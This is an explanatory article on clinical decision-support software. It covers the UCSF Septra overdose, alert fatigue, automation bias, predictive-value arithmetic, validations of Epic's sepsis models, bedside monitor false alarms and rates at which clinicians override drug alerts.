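# Clinician burnout, alert fatigue and the safe use of clinical decision-support software

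## Decision-support software and the clinician who answers it

Clinical decision-support software uses a patient's data to give clinicians warnings, reminders, risk scores or recommendations. Most of it runs inside the electronic health record, the program in which doctors write orders, pharmacists check them and nurses record what they have given. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist usually reads the output and decides what to do, so the software's safety depends largely on whether they act on its good warnings and reject its bad advice.

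### The Septra overdose

In 2013, staff at the UCSF Benioff Children's Hospital in San Francisco gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, about 39 tablets of an antibiotic. The correct dose was one tablet, according to UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015). Garcia has NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare genetic condition that causes repeated infections, and he had come in for a routine colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case.

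*Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) describes how the error began with a unit of measurement. A resident (a doctor in training) had ordered the antibiotic Septra by body weight, and a pharmacist asked her to change the entry so that the dose came to 160 mg. The Epic record system kept the unit she had used last, so when she typed 160, meaning milligrams, it stored 160 mg per kilogram. Because each tablet contains 160 mg, the order was now for 38.5 tablets, one for each kilogram Garcia weighed.

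Wachter says in Health Data Management's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Health IT* that the resident and then the pharmacist received alerts, but nobody acted on them. The resident's colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, Seegert (2015) reports from a talk by Wachter that clinicians at the hospital received a large number of alerts, often about trivial matters, and that the system could not distinguish serious errors from small inaccuracies. A robot then filled the order and sent up the tablets in sealed, barcoded packets.

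Brooke Levitt, a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months, was covering a ward she did not know. A dose of 39 tablets seemed large to her, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016). She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but decided against it. When she scanned the barcode on the first packet, the intended dose came up as 39 tablets. She thought the boy, Garcia, might be on a research programme. Garcia's mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, which Salber lists among the contributing causes, and he swallowed them all. The staff found the mistake only when he complained of anxiety, mild confusion and a tingling that left him "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after the dose he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but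 he recovered.

The accounts differ in small details. Seegert gives the boy's age as 12, and some writers round the 38.5 tablets up. All of them rely on Wachter, who interviewed the people involved after they knew the outcome, so what the staff were thinking at each step is recollection. The sequence of actions is more certain, and it includes two different human failures. The resident and the pharmacist dismissed a correct warning, and Levitt carried out a wrong instruction despite her own doubt. Wachter explains her action by saying that people have become "so used to it being righter than we are". Researchers call this habit automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or assume all is well when it gives no warning, instead of checking for oneself.

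Levitt's scan was a real safety check, and it worked as designed. A barcode scan compares the packet in the nurse's hand with the order in the record. It can catch the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not a wrong order, because it uses the order as its reference.

Fixing one failure can worsen the other. Training that persuaded doctors to trust the computer more might have saved Garcia at the resident's screen, but it would have made Levitt even less likely to interrupt the head nurse.

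Both failures can occur with much simpler technology. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who moved to a rehabilitation facility with a tenfold error in her dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The admitting resident correctly converted the dose from milligrams to micrograms but did not notice that it was wrong. The pharmacist got a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, overrode it, and did not call the doctor, although hospital policy required it. A nurse copied out the order and documented that the patient had received the dose.

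Cases like these show that these failures happen and how they happen, but not how often. They also leave out the errors that computers prevent. Wachter himself told UCSF that patients are far safer with computers than without them.

### What the software takes in and puts out

Much of the software in daily use applies fixed rules. A drug-interaction checker pairs a newly ordered drug with each medicine the patient already takes, looks up each pair in a table of known interactions, and gives a warning when it finds a match. An allergy checker compares the order with the allergies in the record, and a dose checker compares the amount with a permitted range. A care reminder appears when the patient meets some condition and the record doesn't show the step that should follow. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*,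 interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, whose reminders covered tasks such as preventing blood clots and completing resuscitation plans.

Errors in a patient's record can trigger unnecessary alerts. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026), a clinician complained that once itching, a common side effect of opioids, has been entered as an allergy, every later opioid order sets off an allergy warning. Khan and Schnipper interviewed 22 people at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, 15 of them clinicians who receive the alerts. Roughly 430 others never answered the invitation, so the 15 clinicians may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

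Predictive risk scores combine many measurements, such as pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate how likely an event is. One such event is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The hospital sets a threshold, and the software flags any patient whose score crosses it. Because no single entry in the record triggers the flag, it is harder for the clinician to judge than an allergy warning. Clinicians in Boston often named the sepsis alert as unhelpful, and one doubted ever having caught a new case because of it.

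Image readers analyze an X-ray, mammogram or scan and mark a suspicious area, assign a score, or set the image's place in the radiologist's queue. Language-model assistants take free text, such as clinical notes or a doctor's question, and write a summary of the chart, a list of possible diagnoses or a draft plan. Unlike a rule-based checker, which can only produce the warnings in its table, a language model can produce any sentence, and its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. Wachter also discusses this problem in a conversation for Stanford Medicine about overtrust and keeping people engaged with machines that are right most of the time.

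Some decision support works without warnings. Khan and Schnipper count dashboards, note templates and order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a common situation) among its forms. These shape the decision while the clinician is making it, whereas an alert usually comes afterwards and flags a possible problem.

### Interruptive and passive alerts

An interruptive alert is a warning that the clinician must answer before continuing work, while a passive alert, such as an icon or a coloured flag, requires no response. Khan and Schnipper cite a study of a large academic health system in which interruptive alerts fired 53,106 times a month on the inpatient side and made up 73.6% of all alerts. They took about 71 hours of clinicians' time a month, which works out to just under five seconds per alert.

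An alert is passive if the clinician does not have to respond to it, even if it appears in a box in the middle of the screen. PSQH's *Small Effort, Big Payoff… Automated Maximum Dose Alerts with Hard Stops* describes an overdose of amphotericin B, an antifungal drug that comes in two forms with different safe doses. A warning appeared with an instruction to verify that the dose did not exceed 1.5 mg per kilogram, but the system did not require the prescriber to acknowledge it. The prescriber pressed Enter, as is usual at the end of an entry, and the warning disappeared. The pharmacist then mistook the order for the other form of the drug, and the nurse did not notice the error either.

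Passive and interruptive alerts have different weaknesses. The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed mostly overlooked passive alerts, which were easy to miss. Interruptive alerts were harder to miss, but the doctors learned to recognise them by their appearance and dismiss them without reading them. They also inferred an alert's importance from its buttons. One reasoned that if an alert really mattered, the designers would not have given it a "not now" option.

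### Four outcomes of a warning system

For any patient at any moment, a danger is either present or absent, and the software either gives an alert or doesn't. Each of the four combinations has its own right response and way of going wrong.

| Outcome | Danger | Alert | Right response | How the clinician can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | Present | Yes | Act on it | Dismisses it, and the patient comes to harm |
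| False alarm | Absent | Yes | Dismiss it | Obeys it and changes sound treatment |
| Missed danger | Present | No | Find the error unaided | Takes the silence for safety |
| Correct silence | Absent | No | Carry on | Little, apart from needless re-checking |

The dose warnings in Garcia's case were correct alerts. The barcode scan was a missed danger because it did not flag a potentially lethal order. The same table applies to image-reading software, where a mark on healthy tissue is a false alarm and an unmarked tumour is a missed danger.

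Counting cases in each row gives the usual measures of quality:

- Sensitivity is the share of dangers that set off an alert: correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + missed dangers).
- Specificity is the share of safe situations in which the software stays silent: correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alarms).
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alarms).

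The phrase "false alarm rate" can mean false alarms as a share of all alerts or as a share of all safe situations, and these two rates can differ widely. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two and call the first the inappropriate alert rate.

A harder problem is who decides whether a danger was present. Ray and colleagues define positive predictive value by how many alerts "were supposed to fire". By that test the warning about the itchy opioid is correct, because the record lists an allergy and the rule worked as its makers intended, but to the doctor it is a false alarm. Khan and Schnipper found the same gap between people who maintain alerts and people who receive them. An information-systems employee asked first whether an alert fired as intended, and considered one that clinicians accept 20% of the time "a really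 good" one. A hospital can therefore accurately report a high predictive value for an alert that its doctors consider almost worthless. The clinical standard is what matters for patient safety, so "false alarm" here means an alert that fires when the danger it warns of is absent.

### Override, alert fatigue, workload and burnout

An override is the dismissal of an alert without following its advice. When a doctor keeps the order but ticks "will monitor", some researchers count this as an override and others as an acceptance. An override can be appropriate. PSNet holds that most alerts from ordering systems are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should ignore them in most cases. The harmful overrides are the inappropriate ones, which reviewers judge to be wrong using stated clinical criteria. Identifying them is slow because reviewers have to check patients' records, and only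 3 of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined report a rate of appropriate or inappropriate overrides.

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians see so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they pay less attention to alerts, including useful ones. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* describes a case at a children's hospital where doctors overlooked relevant information about how a patient might react to a drug because it appeared among many trivial notices. The patient had a potentially lethal reaction.

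Only one of those 22 reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Many studies use override rates or response times instead. Newton and colleagues object that fatigue is a state of mind and that clicks are a poor guide to it. A doctor who dismisses an alert quickly may have stopped looking, or may have recognised a familiar alert at a glance. The doctors in their study described three different experiences as alert fatigue. Sometimes they did not notice the alert, sometimes they recognised its type and cleared it unread, and sometimes they read it properly and found the effort wearing. The third is not inattention, though some of the doctors said that it led there in time.

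Ray and colleagues propose a stricter test, based on a sustained fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This clearly improves on counting overrides, although they present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It would also miss newcomers who pick up inattention from colleagues, because such newcomers have no attentive baseline to compare against. Colleagues told the resident in San Francisco to ignore the alerts, and one of the Australian doctors described watching others click them away with a groan.

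Workload is the amount of work a clinician must do in a given time and the mental effort it takes. Alerts are a small part of it. Newton's doctors also dealt with pagers, emails, WhatsApp messages, phone calls and interruptions in the corridor, and some who normally read their alerts stopped doing so on a busy ward round. Levitt's reluctance to disturb the head nurse is also an example of workload, in this case the nurse's.

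Burnout is a work-related state with three parts, which the psychologist Christina Maslach built into the Maslach Burnout Inventory, the questionnaire used in most burnout research. Emotional exhaustion is the feeling of being used up by work. Depersonalisation is a callous or impersonal attitude towards patients. Reduced personal accomplishment is the sense of no longer doing anything worthwhile in the job. Respondents report how often they have various feelings about work, and each part is scored separately, so two people labelled burnt out in the same study may have different complaints.

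Ordinary tiredness overlaps only with the exhaustion on that list. It follows a night shift or a bad week and goes away with sleep, whereas burnout builds up over months and persists after a free weekend. Alert fatigue is narrower than either because it concerns only alerts. It was usually limited to particular types of alert, and none of the doctors in Newton's study was fatigued by all of them. A rested doctor who loves the job can still dismiss the twentieth identical pop-up of the day without reading it, while an exhausted doctor may read a rare alert in full.

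Burnout and alert fatigue affect each other. One doctor told Newton and colleagues that when drained "you feel [...] less compassionate, and you might dismiss things more", and others thought that irritating alerts, along with other stresses, could contribute to burnout. But the interviews also led Newton and colleagues to think that clearing alerts without reading them may protect some doctors from burnout, because it saves effort. If they are right, the doctors who dismiss the most alerts unread could be among the least burnt out. The study had no burnout scores or click records to test this.

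## Why most warnings are false alarms

Software that classifies most patients correctly can still give mostly false warnings. The dangers it is meant to detect are usually rare, so a small error rate among the many safe patients produces more alerts than the few patients in danger do.

### From accuracy to predictive value

Suppose software screens 1,000 patients for a danger with a prevalence of 2%, so 20 patients have it. The software's sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 16 of those 20 and misses four. Its specificity is 90%, so it also flags 10% of the 980 safe patients, or 98 people. Clinicians receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 14%.

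The same steps work for any numbers. As a share of all patients, correct alerts equal sensitivity × prevalence, and false alarms equal (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Therefore:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

When a danger is rare, specificity affects the predictive value of an alert far more than sensitivity does. Perfect sensitivity would add only four correct alerts in this example and raise the predictive value to 17%. Raising specificity from 90% to 98% cuts the false alarms from 98 to about 20 and raises the predictive value to about 45%. An alert is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right unless specificity is above 98.4%.

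The software is much more reliable when it does not raise an alert. Of the 886 patients it does not flag, 882 are safe. A vendor could truthfully advertise the original version as about 90% accurate, because it classifies 898 of the 1,000 patients correctly, but clinicians who respond to its alerts find that six out of seven are false.

### What the alert threshold trades away

Someone has to choose the threshold, the risk score at which an alert appears. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, describes the consequences of that choice. It models the scores of safe patients as one bell curve and the scores of patients in danger as another, further to the right. The curves overlap because some safe patients look ill and some patients in danger look well. The distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, written d′, measures how well the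 software tells the groups apart. The threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and every patient whose score falls to the right of it sets off an alert.

Moving the line to the left catches more patients in danger and more safe ones as well. Moving it to the right does the reverse. Neither move changes d′, which improves only with better data or a better model. If the two curves have the same width, the software in the example has a d′ of about 2.1, and the choices for the same 1,000 patients look like this:

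| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct alerts | False alarms | Missed dangers | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Lower threshold, same software | 90% | 80% | 18 | 196 | 2 | 8% |
| Higher threshold, same software | 53% | 98% | about 11 | about 20 | about 9 | 35% |
| Better software (d′ about 2.9) | 80% | 98% | 16 | about 20 | 4 | 45% |

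With the lower threshold, the software finds two more patients but raises 98 more false alarms, or 49 for each additional patient. The higher threshold removes most false alarms, but the software misses nearly half of the patients in danger. A hospital cannot get the results in the bottom row by changing a setting.

Predictive value also depends on where the software runs. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated alarm system that caught 80% of faults and gave false alarms in 40% of safe cases. They varied only how often faults occurred. When about 5% of cases were faulty, one alarm in ten was correct, and when about 82% were, nine in ten were correct. A hospital that moves an alert from intensive care to a general ward, where the danger is rarer, should expect the predictive value to fall even if the software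 is unchanged.

### Why a clinician might reasonably ignore an alert

A clinician who knows that 14% of an alert's warnings are correct, but can't tell at a glance which ones, will make more correct decisions by dismissing them all than by obeying them all. Out of 114 alerts, dismissing is correct for 98 and obeying is correct for 16. But each of the 16 wrongly dismissed warnings leaves a patient in danger. Experience may not correct the habit, because at this rate about a third of all runs of seven alerts contain no true one.

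The flaw lies in counting both kinds of error equally. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, sets out a rule, credited to Yang, that gives each outcome its own value and adds the option of checking. Checking beats ignoring when

predictive value × (benefit of catching the danger + harm of missing it) > cost of the check

At a predictive value of 14%, clinicians check about seven alerts for each real case they find. Checking is worthwhile if catching that case rather than missing it does enough good to justify the effort of those checks, as it easily does for sepsis. Checking is also better than acting on every alert if the unnecessary treatment it prevents is harmful or expensive enough.

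The rule does not settle how much a check takes away from other work on a busy ward. At five minutes each, the 114 checks take nine and a half hours, or 36 minutes for each patient found. On a quiet shift, the clinician should make them. On a busy one, the time may come from a patient who is visibly ill. Ignoring an alert that is probably false can then be defensible, but it still fails the patient if the alert was true.

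### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

People respond less to alarms after repeated false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered a share of alarms that roughly matched the share that were true. The other 10% answered all of them or none.

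Matching of this kind is an odd compromise. If a quarter of the alarms are true and a student answers a random quarter of them, the student makes the right decision 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for answering none. The student also still misses three-quarters of the real dangers.

Manzey and his co-authors found that averages can give the false impression that people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. In their first experiment, 56 students in a simulated chemical plant ordered supplies while an alarm system monitored the quality of the product. The students had been told how accurate the system was but could not check its results. They gained two points for a right decision about an alarm and lost two for a wrong one. When only 10% of alarms were true, the students answered about 16% of them on average in the final block. When 70% or 90% were true, they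 answered almost all. The average at the low end looks like matching, but individuals differed considerably. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically every one.

The second experiment is more encouraging. A new group of 80 students could check each alarm against the raw data, which took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored them all. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% for the group in which seven alarms in ten were true, because students who trusted the alarms were more likely to obey them without checking. But checking left less time for the other task, and students facing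 mostly unreliable alarms completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 for their counterparts in the first experiment.

Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds changed little. Only three of 60 students in the third experiment ignored more than 80% of their alarms. But according to Schuler, participants in the fourth experiment ignored alarms when the researchers increased the load from other tasks. This condition is the closest to a hospital ward, and field studies have to determine whether clinicians respond the same way.

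Schuler also pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. When predictive value was ten percentage points higher, the share of alarms people obeyed without checking was about seven points higher. People checked alarms less as predictive value rose, but that slope is much less certain because only three of the studies measured checking of alarms.

A reliability threshold from aviation and process-control research often comes up in this debate. Wickens and Dixon (2007), as described by Schuler, compared people working with and without an automated aid, using 35 results from 20 studies. People did worse with the aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, so the 70% figure is a rough average.

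That figure refers to reliability, the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct, including its decisions not to alert. It doesn't refer to the predictive value of a hospital alert. The software in the worked example is about 90% reliable but has a predictive value of 14%. The two numbers stay closer together in the laboratory, where experimenters make dangers common so that they can collect enough data in an hour. Wickens and Dixon's result is therefore not grounds for rejecting an alert that is usually wrong, or for accepting one because its vendor advertises 90% accuracy.

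The students in these experiments also differ from clinicians in ways that could push the results in either direction. They risked losing points and a few euros, whereas a patient may die if a doctor makes a mistake. Their checks always gave a correct answer within seconds, but checking a sepsis alert can mean reading a chart, examining the patient and waiting for blood tests, and the answer may still be unclear.

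### How accurate are sepsis models?

Sepsis models are a hospital example of this arithmetic. Epic, which makes the record system involved in the Garcia overdose, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers published an external validation, which means they tested the model independently of Epic, using patients at their own hospital, Michigan Medicine. The model did poorly at separating patients who developed sepsis from those who did not.

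Researchers usually measure this ability by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in early external tests of the first version of Epic's model. The model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor was one likely weakness. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

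Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025 Epic counted 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still ran the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

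| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Specificity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's predictive values ranged from 7% to 14% on the same patients at the same sensitivity. But at least three-quarters of the patients the new version flagged did not go on to meet the criteria for sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

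These percentages count each hospital visit once, so they may understate how often clinicians see false alarms. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. If each score had an independent 1% chance of giving a false alarm, a patient without sepsis who had 93 scores would have a 61% chance of at least one. Real scores from one patient resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but frequent scoring still creates many chances for a false alarm. When Wong and colleagues judged every score separately, they found that staff would have had to evaluate between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, and between 24 and 69 to find one who developed it within four hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce the number of alerts, but most of those left would still be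 false.

The test may overstate the model's accuracy because Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. The model's alerts were already live, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later made it look correct. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. The analysis also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as undetected would lower the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

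The case for the model is stronger than its predictive value suggests. When it flagged a patient correctly, it did so a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before a clinician first showed suspicion of sepsis by ordering an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture. A nurse who finds one such patient among four or eight flagged may consider the effort worthwhile. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

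*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other prediction tools also had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside tests than Epic had reported. The second sepsis model is an exception so far, since the four sites' results roughly match Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

Rival models may do better. Wong and colleagues report that Epic's second version had a lower AUROC than those published for COMPOSER, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System and Sepsis Watch, for which other researchers published a multisite validation in 2025. Epic's version did better than several simple scores that hospitals calculate from vital signs and laboratory tests. These comparisons don't give a reliable ranking, because the studies used different patients. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that the prevalence of sepsis and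 the definition of a case strongly affect a model's results, and that a hospital needs to know the predictive value at the threshold it will use. Wong and colleagues regard a high alert burden as a limitation of all sepsis prediction models.

### Bedside monitors and wearable sensors

Bedside monitors have the same problem on a larger scale, because they test for danger continuously. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm recorded in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

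Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of them false. They compared seven channels of the heart tracing with other signals, such as blood pressure. Two of them rated the same sample of alarms and agreed 95% of the time. The proportion of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow one. Ordinary movement, such as brushing teeth, can resemble a dangerous rhythm on most channels while a single clean channel, often not on display, shows a normal heartbeat.

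The 88.8% figure should be read with caution because it covers only six types of alarm, not all 2.5 million alarms, and because one patient, whose heart signal was weak on most channels, set off 45% of the alarms that the nurses examined. Even so, the true alarms were rarely urgent. Excluding one patient whose implanted device was correcting the rhythm, Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 12 lasted at least 30 seconds, the guideline threshold for treatment. Those 12 came from six patients, all of whom were in danger of dying.

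Staff who hear hundreds of alarms for every one that signals real danger have good reason to expect the next to be harmless. Drew and colleagues describe a patient at another hospital who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Wearable sensors now allow continuous monitoring on ordinary wards, where staff have usually measured vital signs every four to six hours. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. It found that the sensors consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, but the effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed, and alarm overload was among the problems for nurses. The review mapped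 the research without grading its quality, so this consistent benefit is weaker evidence than it would be if weak studies had been excluded.

Deterioration is rarer on ordinary wards than in intensive care, so if a sensor is equally accurate in both settings, a larger share of its alarms will be false on the ward. Ward patients also walk about, wash and eat, which disturbs the signal.

### Why vendors and hospitals set thresholds low

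*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* states that manufacturers purposely set monitor alarms to a low specificity. The people who choose an alert threshold have an incentive to accept false alarms. If the software misses a danger, a patient is injured, the record shows that no alert appeared, and the company or hospital committee that chose the threshold gets most of the blame. A false alarm takes up a few seconds or minutes of a clinician's time, which nobody records, and has almost no effect on the people who chose the threshold.

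Signal detection theory shows how far this can move the threshold. An alert is worth giving when the probability of danger is greater than

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

If a vendor considers a missed danger 100 times as bad as a false alarm, its software should warn whenever the probability of danger is above about 1%. But if each false alarm does five times as much harm as the vendor assumed, because it also makes clinicians less attentive to the next alert, the threshold should be nearly 5%. These figures are invented, but anyone who ignores the effect on clinicians' attention will set the threshold too low.

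This is an inference from incentives, and direct evidence about vendors' motives is thin. The evidence that hospitals do the same thing is better. Drew and colleagues list their monitors' factory settings next to the hospital's own. The factory setting for accelerated ventricular rhythm was a silent message, which the hospital had changed to two beeps. That alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month. Nearly 95% of these alarms were false, and guidelines advise no treatment even for the true ones. The hospital had also lowered the limit for a fast heart rate from 150 beats a minute to 130. One patient with a persistent irregular rhythm, whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135, set off 15,433 fast-heart-rate alarms in six days. The factory limit would presumably have prevented most of them. The hospital had, however, made some other alarms quieter.

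Low alert thresholds are sometimes justified. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour's delay in sepsis treatment with a 4% increase in mortality, and a risk that serious justifies many unnecessary checks. Schuler describes an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots performed better with a traffic warning that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced false alarms and misses equally often.

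Even people who don't have to worry about lawsuits can fear a miss more than a false alarm. The students in Manzey's plant experiment lost the same number of points for either error. When 90% of alarms were true, they often obeyed without checking, which meant accepting a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm. When 90% were false, they checked nearly every alarm rather than accept a 10% risk of missing a fault. People who design or approve alerts, or adjust bedside monitors, probably share that preference. Each of them can defend a low threshold for a single alert, but the same nurse has to answer all the resulting alerts.

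## How often warnings are overridden, and how often wrongly

Clinicians override most of the drug-interaction alerts they see. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of these alerts and estimated an override rate of 79.8%. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the rate at 90%.

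Estimates of how many of these overrides are mistakes vary far more widely, from 3.2% to over 90% across the studies in the preprint. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

### Why override rates vary

The 95% confidence interval is 73.0% to 86.7% in the preprint and 85% to 95% in the earlier meta-analysis. These intervals describe uncertainty about the average across studies, not the range a hospital should expect. Rates in the preprint's individual studies ran from 55.4% to 95.7%. The earlier meta-analysis reports an I² of 100%. I² estimates the share of variation between studies that reflects real differences rather than chance, so a value that high means the average combines very different situations. The averages of 80% and 90% are therefore not much use as benchmarks for a particular hospital.

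Some of the variation comes from the type of alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies covering drug interactions, allergies, doses, kidney function and other risks. In one set of intensive care units, prescribers overrode 97.1% of alerts about kidney function but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients.

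Prescribers often override alerts even when doing so takes effort. At University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, prescribers have to type a reason and confirm it with a password before they can override an alert about a very severe interaction. Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues (2022), in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, found that prescribers still overrode 88.2% of 38,409 such alerts. At the hospital in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, physicians had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed every day, and the pharmacist explained why the two drugs should not be combined. The physicians still overrode 65.3% of the alerts.

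Researchers also count overrides differently. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied passive alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. They picked 200 alerts logged as overridden and 182 logged as not overridden, then read the patients' charts. They counted it as an override if a physician cancelled an order after an alert but placed the same order again within 48 hours. By that definition, physicians had overridden 355 of the 382 alerts, including at least 155 of the 182 logged as not overridden.

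The resulting rate of 92.9% doesn't describe the whole department, because Park and colleagues chose 20 medication alerts that physicians often overrode and fixed the mix of cases in advance. Their earlier study of the same hospital, which used only log data, found a rate of 61.9%. The choice of alerts and a change of drug database may explain part of the gap. Still, the reordered prescriptions are a good reason to suspect that other rates based on logs are too low.

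### Why a high override rate can be good work

Suppose a clinician sees 100 alerts, of which five are useful. The clinician is right to reject the other 95. The table compares a clinician who does this with two who have stopped reading the alerts.

| Clinician's behaviour | Override rate | Share of overrides that are wrong | Useful alerts acted on | Right responses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
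| Reads every alert and judges it correctly | 95% | 0% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Dismisses every alert unread | 100% | 5% | 0 of 5 | 95% |
| Accepts every fifth alert unread | 80% | 5% | 1 of 5 | 77% |

Ranking these clinicians by override rate would put the third one first. The share of overrides that are wrong is only a slightly better measure, because 5% sounds harmless even for a clinician who has missed every useful alert. The share of useful alerts that clinicians act on matters most for safety.

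In the Seoul data, the rate of wrong overrides depends heavily on this choice of denominator. The reviewers approved of 92.4% of the physicians' responses. They judged 28 of the 382 alerts clinically appropriate for the patient, and physicians acted on 13 of these and overrode 15. Those 15 make up 4% of all overrides but 54% of the appropriate alerts. The 54% is very rough, because it is based on only 28 alerts and the reviewers often disagreed about which alerts were appropriate. Most research in this area cannot produce this figure, because reviewers examine the overrides and not the alerts that clinicians accepted.

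Clinicians who override alerts more often don't necessarily make much worse decisions. Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, compared the 25 prescribers who overrode these alerts most often with the rest. The first group overrode 95.0% of alerts and the second 78.9%, but the second group's decisions were only slightly better. Reviewers approved of just 29.4% of the overrides they sampled from both groups.

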